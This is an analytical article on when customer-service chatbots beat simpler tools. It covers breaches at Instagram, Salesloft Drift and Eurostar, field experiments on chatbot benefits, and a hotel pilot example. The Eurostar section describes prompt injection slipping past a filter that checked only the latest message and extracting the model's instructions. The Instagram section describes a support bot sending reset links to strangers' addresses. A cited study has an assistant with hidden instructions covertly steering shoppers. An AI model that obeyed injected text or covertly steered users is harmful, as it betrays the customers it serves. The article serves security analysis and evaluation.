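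In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that every component of an agentic system widens its attack surface, and recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests that organisations consider dropping low-value processes instead of automating them. In its summary, which New Business reposted, the NCSC asks readers to consider whether they need AI or could simplify the process.

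In one of the guidance's invented scenarios, an organisation lets an AI agent sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. It also connects a scheduling tool from another company without checking what that tool is allowed to do. An intruder breaks into the scheduling tool. The agent keeps using permissions it received at start-up, although the system should have checked each request, and the intruder moves on to billing and refunds. Two real breaches, one before the guidance and one in progress when it appeared, resemble parts of this scenario.

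### Instagram's recovery tool

Instagram had a real problem for a chatbot to solve. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog that described Instagram's human support as notoriously poor, with locked-out users spending weeks going back and forth with an automated ticketing system. Meta, which owns Instagram, had introduced an AI-assisted tool called High Touch Support that could send a password-reset link during a chat.

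Hackers discovered that the system would send the link to an e-mail address that did not belong to the account. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which started on 17 April 2026 and which Meta discovered on 31 May. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the accounts taken over around that time included those of the Obama White House, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force and the cosmetics chain Sephora. The first two briefly showed pro-Iranian images.

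Intruders could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, though Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had viewed. The total is probably an upper bound. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes its count of 37 users in that state this way because some account owners may have logged in themselves. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which also requires a code or a device to log in, were safe even after a reset.

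People disagree about what failed. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) describes hackers "convincing" the chatbot to let them in. Meta says in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from properly checking the e-mail address against the one on the account.

Both can be true, because a model that passes on a customer's request is doing nothing wrong if ordinary software then checks the address. Security engineers recommend this arrangement, but here the ordinary software failed. The public evidence fits Meta's version fairly well, though Meta has an obvious reason to blame a bug rather than its AI for giving accounts away, and nobody outside the company has published an examination of the code. The hackers needed no ingenious wording, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the trick barely counted as prompt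 injection. He criticised Meta for connecting a support bot to the whole recovery process, which allowed a takeover to be completed in one conversation.

Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the breach and cancelled the outstanding reset links. The company said it would repair the authentication check before bringing the tool back. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026) adds that Meta was also checking its other chatbots.

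On 31 May, the 45th day of the breach, word of the method spread on the messaging service Telegram. If the takeovers had been evenly spaced, there would have been about 450 a day. Ordinary software could have counted the reset links sent to addresses that had never appeared on the account, a number that should have been close to zero.

### The keys to Drift

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. Its maker, Salesloft, had more than 5,000 customers across its products, according to Krebs on Security (2025). To pass a lead on, Drift needs access to the customer's other software, most often Salesforce, where many firms keep their records of clients and support requests. Salesloft therefore held access tokens for its customers' systems, which work for anyone who has them.

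Thieves stole the tokens. Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the thieves used them to copy large amounts of data out of Salesforce, starting by 8 August 2025 and continuing until at least 18 August. Press reports put the number of potentially affected organisations at over 700. The thieves did not need a flaw in Salesforce itself, because the tokens were valid and its software accepted them.

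The theft, as Google describes it, did not involve a language model. The thieves queried the databases directly, which did not require Drift's chatbot to answer any questions. Salesloft later said the thieves had first broken into its account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and then into Drift's cloud servers.

The thieves searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to cloud services such as Amazon's. Customers and staff sometimes paste these into support requests, so a company that stores free text also ends up storing secrets it didn't ask for. A chatbot collects more free text than a form with three fields, though the thieves in this case searched Salesforce records in general, not only chat transcripts.

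Customers also had trouble finding out how far the theft went. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens that linked their products, and Salesloft indicated that customers who did not use Salesforce were unaffected. Eight days later Google warned that all tokens stored in or connected to Drift might be compromised. It had by then learned that somebody used tokens from Drift's e-mail connection on 9 August to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Krebs on Security lists Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services whose tokens were stolen.

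The security trainer Joshua Wright calls the underlying condition "authorization sprawl". Companies grant so many programs so much standing access that an intruder with valid tokens can move between systems without breaking anything, and so without setting off alarms. The NCSC's August 2026 advice is that organisations should count such tokens as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage that could follow if the agent went wrong, and use credentials that expire quickly.

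When one supplier holds many companies' tokens, thefts can become rarer but larger, even if the average number of companies affected stays the same. Suppose 700 companies each keep their own tokens and each has a 1% chance a year of having them stolen. On average, seven companies a year will suffer a theft. If a single supplier keeps all the tokens and has the same 1% chance, the average is still seven a year, but all 700 companies lose their tokens at once, about once a century. A specialist supplier may guard the tokens better than a small shop would, but it is also a far more attractive target. If that raised its yearly chance of theft to 3%, the average would rise to 21 companies a year.

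### Four flaws at Eurostar

Eurostar, which runs trains under the English Channel, had a chatbot on its website for general questions. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes four flaws that Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found in the chatbot. The firm published the findings in December 2025.

- The server checked only the newest message in a conversation for forbidden content and trusted the earlier ones.
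- With that check out of the way, prompt injection could make the model reveal its name and the operator's instructions.
- The chat window displayed the model's output as web code without cleaning it, so the output could run a small program in the user's own browser.
- The server did not properly verify the identifying numbers of conversations and messages.

Eurostar told the newspaper City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that "no sensitive customer data was at risk" (*Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*). Donald agreed that the prompt injection had exposed no other user's data, but was more worried about what would happen once the chatbot handled personal details.

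An analyst who writes as mldangelo went further and argued that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. On this view, a vulnerability requires someone to cross a security boundary and cause demonstrable harm, such as by reading or changing another customer's bookings. If a chatbot can only write text, getting past its filter only changes what it writes. The analyst also argued that the operator's instructions are hardly secret, since AI companies such as Anthropic publish theirs. The analyst accepted the unfiltered web code as a real bug, but one of low severity because the demonstrated attack only let users run the program on themselves.

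The analyst works on a tool for testing the security of language models, and people in that field usually gain from making such flaws sound serious, which makes the argument somewhat more credible. Its definition may be a little too strict, because the same weakness can do harm once someone else sees the chat, such as an employee who opens the transcript. Willing mentions that testers got Lenovo's chatbot to leak live session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. Eurostar's flaws did no known damage because the company had given its chatbot access to so little, and an upgrade that let it change bookings would have removed that protection.

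Eurostar also handled the warning badly. Donald reported the flaws on 11 June 2025, wrote again a week later and got no answer. The company had meanwhile outsourced its reporting process and had no record of the message. When a colleague of Donald's contacted Eurostar through LinkedIn, an executive suggested that the approach might look like blackmail. Eurostar later admitted that it had overlooked the first email, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but criminals could have exploited the flaws during the weeks of delay.

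### Would a form or a person have failed too?

The three cases look alike in a headline about AI chatbots, but different parts failed.

| Case | Role of conversation | Role of permissions and connections | Would a form have failed? | Would human agents have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Some | Large | Only if it accepted a new address and relied on the same faulty check | Sometimes, and more slowly |
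| Drift | None known | Nearly all | Yes, if its supplier held the same tokens | Yes, by a different route |
| Eurostar | Large | None | Not in the same way | No close equivalent |

Instagram is the hardest of these cases to judge. A form that sends links only to the address on file would have been safe, because a stranger could not enter a different one. But some forms ask for an e-mail address and compare it with the account, and with Meta's bug, such a form would have let strangers take over accounts just as easily. Testers would probably have caught the bug on a form, because they always try a wrong address. They could have done the same in the chat, since the check was ordinary software with a yes-or-no answer, so the difficulty of testing language models does not excuse missing the bug.

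Conversation may still have contributed indirectly. Meta built the tool to help people whose problems did not fit the existing process, and some of those people need to use a new address. Any system that makes exceptions needs a way to decide which ones are genuine, and human agents have always found this difficult. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers can also trick support employees into handing over accounts, and that AI bots are "equally eager to help".

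Deceiving employees takes longer, however. If a fraudster needed ten minutes on the phone for each attempt and succeeded one time in five, taking over 20,225 accounts would take about 16,850 hours of calls. That is 47 fraudsters working eight hours a day for the whole 45 days. Some of the agents would surely start discussing the strange calls with each other. Automation removes this limit on speed, whether the system uses a form or a chatbot, so one faulty check can fail thousands of times before anybody investigates.

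At about the same time as the Drift theft, other thieves went after the same sort of data by phoning employees and persuading them to connect a malicious program to their company's Salesforce account. The victims included Adidas, Allianz Life and Qantas, and Google said in August 2025 that one of its own Salesforce databases had been compromised. Removing every chatbot would have prevented the theft through Drift's supplier, but not the thefts by phone.

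A supplier of plain contact forms could have lost the same data if it had held the same tokens, but a form rarely needs them. A form only has to add new leads to the database, not read existing records, so a thief who stole a token limited to adding entries could fill the database with rubbish but could not copy it. A chatbot has to read the records to recognise a returning client and find the right salesperson. The attackers did not get in through Drift's chatbot conversations, but companies may grant such broad access partly because they want those conversations to be well informed.

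Of the three systems, Eurostar's had the flaws most closely tied to conversation, but its customers lost nothing. Its first two flaws could not exist on a static help page, which has no filter to bypass and no hidden instructions to reveal. The other two are ordinary web faults that can also occur in a badly built form or search box.

### More ways in, or more losses?

A larger attack surface does not necessarily lead to a higher rate of loss. Attackers may ignore the new opening because an easier one exists, or use it and find nothing of value. A company might even reduce its losses by adding a chatbot, if the chatbot replaced a call centre whose staff fraudsters had learned to deceive.

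The best collection of evidence so far comes from OWASP. Earlier editions of its list were based on practitioners' votes, but for the 2026 edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also used records of real incidents. Steve Wilson, a co-chair of the project, told ReversingLabs (2026) that it gathered 7,714 records from public databases of software vulnerabilities and AI harms, and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

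Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but on incident counts alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to development teams fighting it hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers found it easier to steal tokens or telephone employees. Comparing well-defended systems with poorly defended ones would help to separate the two explanations. If OWASP is right, small firms that bought a chatbot and did nothing to protect it should be suffering many attacks.

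Misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that somebody might act on, ranks seventh on the list but is among the most common problems in the incident records. This evidence suggests that a company that adds a chatbot is more likely to face a wrong answer about refunds than a successful prompt injection. However, a wrong answer usually harms one customer, while a breach can harm thousands in a month.

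Like failures in the news, these incidents cannot be used to calculate how often chatbots fail, because the records leave out chatbots that had no incident. They also do not show how often forms and call centres lost data while doing the same work. The number of victims can mislead too. One bug affected all 20,225 of the Instagram accounts, so they count as a single failure in an estimate of how often recovery tools fail.

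To test whether account recovery by chatbot increases fraud, an operator could switch it off for a random half of accounts and compare how many accounts strangers take over in each half. Sending half of locked-out visitors to the chatbot and half to a form would work for measuring satisfaction but not security, because a thief who gets the form can reload the page until the chatbot appears. Since a system that refuses everyone would have no fraud, the operator would also need to count the honest owners who never got back in.

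One company's experiment can only detect faults in its own system. Measuring whether chatbots in general lead to more breaches would require studying many companies, because breaches at any one company are rare. Suppose researchers followed 500 companies whose chatbots can act on customers' accounts and 500 similar companies without such chatbots. If the yearly chance of a breach was 3% in the first group and 1% in the second, there would be about 30 breaches in the first group and 10 in the second over two years. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Finding similar companies would be difficult, because firms that give chatbots this access may also be larger, richer and more tempting to attack. Cyber-insurers could attempt such a study if they asked every client what its chatbot can do.

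They would also need to know what caused each breach, and public records are a poor source for this. Maine's register lists the number of people affected by the Instagram breach and the date Meta discovered it, but the entry under "Description of the Breach" is "Other".

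## When does a chatbot do better than the simpler tool?

The evidence on chatbots' benefits is much better than the evidence on attacks, because a shop can learn within weeks whether a chatbot increases sales, but it would take years to find out whether chatbots cause more breaches. Most of the evidence on benefits comes from randomised field experiments, in which a company gives a new tool to a random share of its customers or staff and compares them with the rest.

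### Answering shoppers when nobody else would

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven experiments that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024.

| Use of AI | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Automatic "no service" message | Sales up 16.3% |
| Rewriting search queries | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
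| Writing product descriptions | Existing text, often little or none | Sales up 2.1% |
| Writing marketing messages | Staff-written messages | No clear effect on sales |
| Rewriting titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | No clear effect on sales |
| Contesting payment disputes for sellers | Human staff | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live chats | Agents replying in English | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

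The last two results are the platform's own, and it did not say whether chance could explain them.

The chatbot experiment covered 44,614 people who had asked a question before buying. The platform kept its few human agents for problems after a sale, so the control group got the usual message that no service was available. The chatbot raised the share who bought something from about 6.0% to 7.3%.

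Telling shoppers that nobody will help may discourage them from buying, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is. The platform therefore also tested human agents, and a chatbot that passed unresolved questions to them. The reported effects imply the following average spending per person.

| What the shopper got | Average spending |
|---|---|
| "No service" message | $1.69 |
| Human agent | $1.89 |
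| Chatbot | $1.96 |
| Chatbot, then a human agent if needed | $2.11 |

The chatbot added 27 cents, and human agents would have added 20, about three-quarters as much. The seven-cent difference could easily be chance, since the data fit anything from a 6% loss to a 14% gain. Most of the benefit came from answering shoppers at all, in whatever language they used.

Two of the smaller gains came from using AI to improve a simpler tool. For searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, a model interpreted each query and rewrote it for the search engine, which returned an ordinary page of results. AI-written descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products with fewer than 50 words of English text and had no clear effect on the others. Neither use needs a chat window, and a model that only rewrites searches can't promise a customer a refund. The advert titles probably failed because nobody had adapted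 the model to advertising, so it left out keywords that shoppers search for.

Higher sales don't prove that shoppers benefited, but returns did not rise and product ratings did not fall. The platform withheld the chat transcripts, so the researchers could not count false answers. One of the five authors worked for the platform and two were its consultants.

### A sales agent on a hundred websites

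In a newer and much larger trial, a company tested its own sales agent, Javo (Tannenbaum, 2026, *Selling in the Wild*). It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to an agent that ran on a general-purpose model, or to no agent. Between May and September 2026, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

The trial favoured businesses whose buyers ask many questions, such as furniture shops and island resorts, so a parcel carrier should not expect the same result. Javo also greeted visitors who had spent 25 seconds on a product page, while the no-agent group saw the site unchanged. A plain pop-up with delivery times and the returns policy might have produced some of the 10%, but nobody tested one.

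On 20 sites with staffed live chat, 11.26% of visitors who talked to Javo made a purchase or booking or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to a person. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person. The comparison leaves out visitors who never started a chat, and people who open a chat with an AI may differ from those who open one with a person. Still, Javo introduced itself as an AI, and the results show no sign of the collapse in sales that Luo and colleagues found when a chatbot caller disclosed what it was. One likely reason is that these visitors had chosen to chat.

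Javo's training rewarded replies that had come before a purchase, a booking or a sales lead, which are not always the replies that serve the customer best. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a shopping assistant with secret instructions to favour one of two novels shifted people's choices. Tannenbaum reports that returns, complaints and unsupported claims about products stayed within limits set in advance. That is reassuring, but a buyer persuaded to buy a slightly worse sofa may never complain.

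### Helping the person who answers

A company can also give the AI to its staff, so that customers still talk to a person. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The company introduced it in stages, so they compared agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

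The tool ran on GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, and the company introduced it in late 2020 and 2021, according to Sherwood News. Current models would probably give better suggestions, though the best agents might still gain little from them.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test of a similar assistant at Taobao, the main marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. The test covered 5,940 fairly new agents and about 2.56 million chats in early 2024. Agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats.

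Customers rated the service slightly higher, but agents didn't solve more of their problems, which a company looking only at ratings would have missed. The best fifth of agents got worse on both measures, perhaps because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

### When the AI handles the chat itself

In August 2024 Alibaba went further and let an AI agent talk to Taobao's customers under human supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The AI took only standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of chats. Its supervisors could step in at any time, and software alerted them when a chat was going badly. In the control group, people handled every chat.

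Chats with the AI were shorter and led to about as many repeat contacts, but customers rated them substantially lower. When a chat went beyond what the AI could do, a supervisor could usually take over without a loss of quality. When the software alerted a supervisor because a customer was already frustrated, the intervention often failed. Supervisors wrote less in these chats and were slower to look for a solution. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told the Tuck School of Business that supervisors expect such chats to be hard to save and so try less.

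Pay may have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on the harder chats but not on the standardised ones. Both groups were paid this way, so pay alone can't explain why customers rated the AI lower, but it gave supervisors little reason to work hard at rescuing a standardised chat.

The harder chats, which the AI didn't handle, got better because workers had more attention for them. Across all chats, service got faster and quality hardly changed. Alibaba could reasonably call that a success, even though the change that helped customers with harder problems made the experience worse for those with simple ones.

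### Job interviews by AI

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel tested an AI interviewer on people applying for real jobs. The jobs were entry-level customer-service posts in the Philippines, advertised in 48 postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 of the 70,884 applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. The main results compare the first two groups, which together had 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

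Applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same percentage, so the additional hires were no quicker to leave than the rest. The recruiters had therefore probably not just become more lenient, although 30 days is a short time to judge an employee.

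The AI also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, about 7% of which had technical problems. Even so, nearly four in five applicants given a choice picked the AI.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) reports a less favourable result. When a recruitment platform required an AI interview, 75% of the people invited did not complete the interview. In two experiments, candidates shortlisted with the help of AI interviews passed a later human interview more often, by 17.5 and 20 percentage points, though both estimates are imprecise and the larger one could be due to chance. The employer may get a better shortlist, but applicants have to spend time on an interview that CV screening would not require.

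### The missing comparison with a rule-based tool

None of these experiments compares a chatbot with a well-made simple tool that does the same job. In the sales experiments, shoppers in the control groups still had the ordinary website, so the results show that a chatbot can add something to an existing site, but not whether a better site would have added as much.

| AI tool | Compared with the website alone | Compared with people | Compared with a rule-based bot |
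|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping platform's chatbot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Javo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assistants for support agents | No | Yes, people without the AI | No |
| Alibaba's AI agent | No | Yes | No |
| AI job interviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft's support bot | No | No | Yes, randomised |
| Software company's support agent | No | No | Yes, before and after |

*AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (Peng, Swiatek and colleagues, 2024) describes the most direct test, which involved a support bot that helps Microsoft's own developers with login and access problems. With the old bot, people clicked through a flowchart of categories to find links to documents. The new one ran on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, accepted questions in ordinary language and answered from the same documents.

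In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each session to either a flowchart bot or a language-model bot. Developers asked for an engineer in 99 of 578 sessions with the flowchart bot (17.1%) and in 66 of 835 with the language-model bot (7.9%). Both bots used the same documents, so the difference came from how people found the answer and how the bot presented it. All the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells both kinds of bot.

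The result is good evidence that a chatbot sometimes does better than a menu, but it has two weaknesses. Developers who gave up without asking for an engineer count as successes, as they would in a containment rate. The flowchart also may not have been the best simple tool, since a search box over the same documents would have let people type their question too.

The saving would also have been small. If the new bot had handled all 1,413 sessions in the five-month test, engineers would have had about 130 fewer requests than with the flowchart. At about ten minutes per request, that is 22 hours of work, worth $1,300 at $60 an hour, which is probably less than the bot cost to build. A service with a hundred times as many users would save $130,000. The chatbot would be better than the flowchart for each user at either service, but only the larger service would clearly gain from building it.

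By contrast, *Replacing Rule-Based Bots with AI Agents* (K R, Kausikan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that sells software to businesses and replaced its scripted bot with an AI agent. In the seven months after the change, more requests reached human staff than in a comparable seven months before. Staff also resolved them better after a difficult transition, and more of their work was troubleshooting. The AI agent may have been better at recognising when a customer needed a person, but the study had no control group, so a new product version or a change in customers could also explain the shift.

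A small test in *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) compared two bots for child-helpline training. People viewed the version with a language model more favourably than the rule-based one, which some called boring and slow. The ratings don't show which version trained them better, but choosing from a menu is a poor way to practise a difficult conversation.

### What the successful uses share

Where chatbots did better, people's questions were usually too varied for a menu. Shoppers asked about thousands of products in many languages, and developers described access problems in their own words. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which a human agent seldom sees but appear often enough in the training data. By contrast, Alibaba's AI agent handled standardised problems for which staff already followed decision trees, and customers preferred the staff.

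The lack of an available person mattered even more in the shopping experiments. When no one is available, even a mediocre chatbot can be worth having, because the alternative is a queue or no answer. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) describes a survey of 400 people in which chatbots were quicker to reach than live agents but resolved fewer requests. Quicker access doesn't justify a chatbot if the company itself made its staff hard to reach by hiding its phone number.

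A human check is neither necessary nor sufficient for a chatbot to do better than the simpler tool. The shopping chatbot and Microsoft's bot worked without one, while Alibaba's AI agent had a supervisor for every chat and still got lower ratings. Whether a check helps seems to depend on its timing. Support agents read a suggestion before the customer saw it, and recruiters reviewed an interview before any applicant was rejected because of it. Alibaba's supervisors often joined a chat after the customer had become angry.

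It is harder to say whether chatbots do better only where errors do little harm, because companies mostly ran these experiments in such settings. A shopper could return a bad purchase, and a developer whose login still failed knew at once that the answer was wrong. Tannenbaum excluded sites that sell age-restricted products and did not let Javo recommend investments. Software also checked Javo's statements about prices and policies against the site's own data before visitors saw them. The results are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for a benefit, where a wrong answer does more harm and may go unnoticed.

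The old arrangement also left room for improvement. AI-written descriptions helped products that had almost no description before, and the shopping chatbot's large gain was measured against an automatic refusal. Most service departments report poor returns on AI, so these gains may also be partly due to the companies involved, which were capable enough to run a proper experiment.

### Klarna's three positions

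Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has become an example both for and against chatbots. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and that each took under two minutes on average. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, as Fortune (2024) reported.

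The number is plausible as a measure of volume. If 700 agents split 2.3 million chats over 21 eight-hour days, each would handle about 20 an hour. Taobao's agents can manage about the same rate, even though their chats last nearly eight minutes, because they handle between two and three at a time. But the calculation counts every chat, including those that solved nothing and those that a clear page about payment dates would have made unnecessary.

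In May 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). The new staff worked freelance, and one aim was to replace the thousands of workers Klarna employed through outsourcing firms. CX Dive reported that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of enquiries, the same share as at its launch. Many accounts nevertheless treat the hiring as a retreat from AI, and the Tuck School's article says Klarna scaled its system down. Klarna said it was "evolving" its strategy, according to Finextra.

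By early 2026, Klarna estimated that its assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna had thus expanded its use of AI while hiring people for the cases the AI handled badly. This combination is more typical of other companies than the headlines from either year suggest. In a Gartner survey, 85% of service leaders were adding tasks to their human agents' jobs, while 31% had made or planned layoffs because of AI.

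Klarna also says that repeat problems have fallen by 25% since it introduced the assistant. That is a much better measure than the number of chats, but Klarna did not publish a comparison group, and its app or help pages may have improved over the same period. Like the shopping platform's results, Klarna's experience supports using a chatbot backed by human staff, but it can't show how much of the work needed a conversation.

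### Who pays for learning by deployment

According to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*, Siemiatkowski once said he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig". A serious argument for volunteering is that some faults appear only in public use, as with New York's chatbot, and early launches reveal them while most systems still do fairly limited damage. Regulators, rivals and the public can then learn from these faults before more capable systems arrive.

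The field experiments support part of this argument. Recruiters' forecasts about AI interviews were wrong, and it would have been hard to show in a laboratory how supervisors treat customers whom an AI has already annoyed. Refusing to deploy also has a downside, since people on the shopping platform who didn't have the chatbot got no help.

But a company can volunteer to test a chatbot, whereas its customers usually find out about the test by using the product. Tannenbaum required written consent from each website's owner to randomise its visitors. The people whose past conversations trained Javo had also consented, but the trial's entry rules don't mention consent from the 14.8 million visitors. Missing consent is a minor matter for a shopper choosing a lamp, and websites test new designs on visitors all the time. It is more serious when the test concerns someone's legal rights or access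 to an account. New York's business owners and the owners of the hijacked Instagram accounts bore the consequences of chatbot failures, and mostly other people will benefit from what was learned.

A company can find a chatbot's faults with less harm to its customers if it starts with a small group. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000, and the operator needs about ten cases to recognise the pattern. If the operator starts with 10,000 people, the fault harms about ten of them. If it launches to a million and takes a month to read the complaints, the fault harms about 1,000. A company can also ask people first whether they want to use the chatbot. Jabarian and Henkel let one group of applicants choose their interviewer, and most chose the AI.

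The argument also depends on operators waiting for the results. Alibaba's experiment with its AI agent ended on 31 August 2024, and the company began giving the agent to all its workers the next day.

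## What would make organisations check the need first?

Alibaba had hundreds of thousands of chats to test its AI agent on. A hotel or a small council has far fewer, but it can still compare a chatbot with a simpler tool before launch. A sensible test has six steps, and the early ones cost little, so an organisation can drop a bad project before spending much on it.

1. Name the task as something a customer wants to get done, such as finding out when the airport shuttle leaves. "Offer a digital concierge" is not a task, because no result could show that it had failed.
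2. Improve the simplest adequate tool and see how many people it still fails.
3. Limit what the chatbot may read and do. An attacker who gains control of it can then gain little.
4. Write down the result that would end the project. A manager who waits until the results are in can nearly always find a figure that went up.
5. Run a pilot in which chance decides who gets the chatbot and who gets the improved tool.
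6. Measure how many problems each group solved, and how many people came back about the same problem.

### A hotel considers a concierge bot

Suppose guests at a 150-room hotel ask about 20,000 questions a year, roughly one per booking. A vendor offers the hotel a concierge chatbot for $6,000 a year. The hotel already has an information page, but it takes three clicks to reach and still lists last summer's pool hours.

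For two weeks, front desk staff write down what guests ask. Most guests ask about breakfast, parking, the shuttle or late check-out. The manager spends $4,000 to rewrite the page, translate it into the guests' most common languages and put a code linking to it in every room. The share of questions that guests resolve without staff rises from 45% to 70%.

The manager can now work out how good the chatbot would have to be. Each question solved without staff saves the front desk five minutes, worth $2, and saves the guest a wait worth $1. The chatbot has to solve 2,000 more questions a year to earn back its $6,000, which is 10% of all questions. Even if it adds no mistakes, it must raise the share solved without staff from 70% to at least 80%. The manager writes this down as the condition for buying it. If the new page had already solved 92% of questions, no chatbot could have earned back its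 price and the hotel could have skipped the pilot.

During the pilot the chatbot can read the information page but not the bookings. It can't offer discounts, and a request for late check-out opens a form that goes to the front desk. An attacker could reach so little that the hotel can reasonably leave attacks out of its calculation.

The pilot covers 2,000 bookings and takes a little over five weeks. A random half of the bookings get the page alone, and the other half get the page and the chatbot. At check-out, staff ask guests what they needed to know and what answer they found. A question counts as solved only if the answer was right and the guest did not also ask the front desk. The chatbot's log could not replace this survey because it does not record the questions of guests who only read the page.

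| Per 1,000 questions (invented) | Old page | New page | New page and chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without staff | 450 | 700 | 740 |
| Costly wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 15 |

Over a year, the chatbot would solve 800 more questions than the new page alone, worth $2,400. It would also give 200 more wrong answers that cost guests money. If each costs a guest $20, say for a taxi after a missed shuttle, the total is $4,000. With the $6,000 fee, the hotel and its guests would be $7,600 a year worse off, so the hotel should keep only the page.

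The chatbot helped some guests. With about 1,000 questions in each group, the true improvement is probably between zero and eight percentage points, less than the ten the hotel needed. A discount would not change the answer, because even a free chatbot would do $1,600 more harm than good.

The hotel would probably have reached the opposite conclusion if it had launched the new page and the chatbot together. Together they would have solved 5,800 more questions a year than the old page, worth $17,400, with no more wrong answers. After $10,000 in costs, the first-year gain would have been $7,400, compared with $15,000 for the new page alone. The vendor could still have truthfully published the result as a success story.

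Another hotel could run the same pilot and be right to buy the chatbot. At a guesthouse with nobody at the desk overnight, each solved question might be worth $15, because guests would otherwise have to wait until morning. The 800 extra answers would then be worth $12,000, and the chatbot would come out $2,000 ahead.

### Guidance that already asks for this

Official bodies have recommended comparing AI with the alternatives for years. The UK's 2020 guidance on chatbots told public bodies to consider improving their web pages first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), asks organisations to consider viable non-AI alternatives to reduce possible harm. One of the principles in the UK government's AI Playbook (2025) is to use the right tool for the job.

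The American framework is voluntary, and its advice to consider alternatives appears in the part on managing risks. A team could therefore follow that advice only after building the chatbot, when dropping the chatbot is hardest.

There is little public evidence on whether organisations follow either document. A team that chooses a help page over a chatbot has nothing to announce, so the successes of such guidance are hard to see. The indirect evidence is not encouraging. New York announced its business chatbot on the same day as a plan to develop a method for choosing the right technology. In Gartner's survey of business leaders, about one organisation in ten didn't know what its function had spent on AI in 2025, and a company that doesn't know what its AI cost can't have compared that cost with the cost of an alternative.

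### New York City's proposed rules

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service. Sundaram reports that they would cover any company doing business in the city, and any system in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication.

Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that failing to disclose an automated system clearly at the start of a conversation would be a deceptive trade practice. The proposed rules would also prohibit promising help and then repeatedly and unreasonably giving people irrelevant menus or wrong answers.

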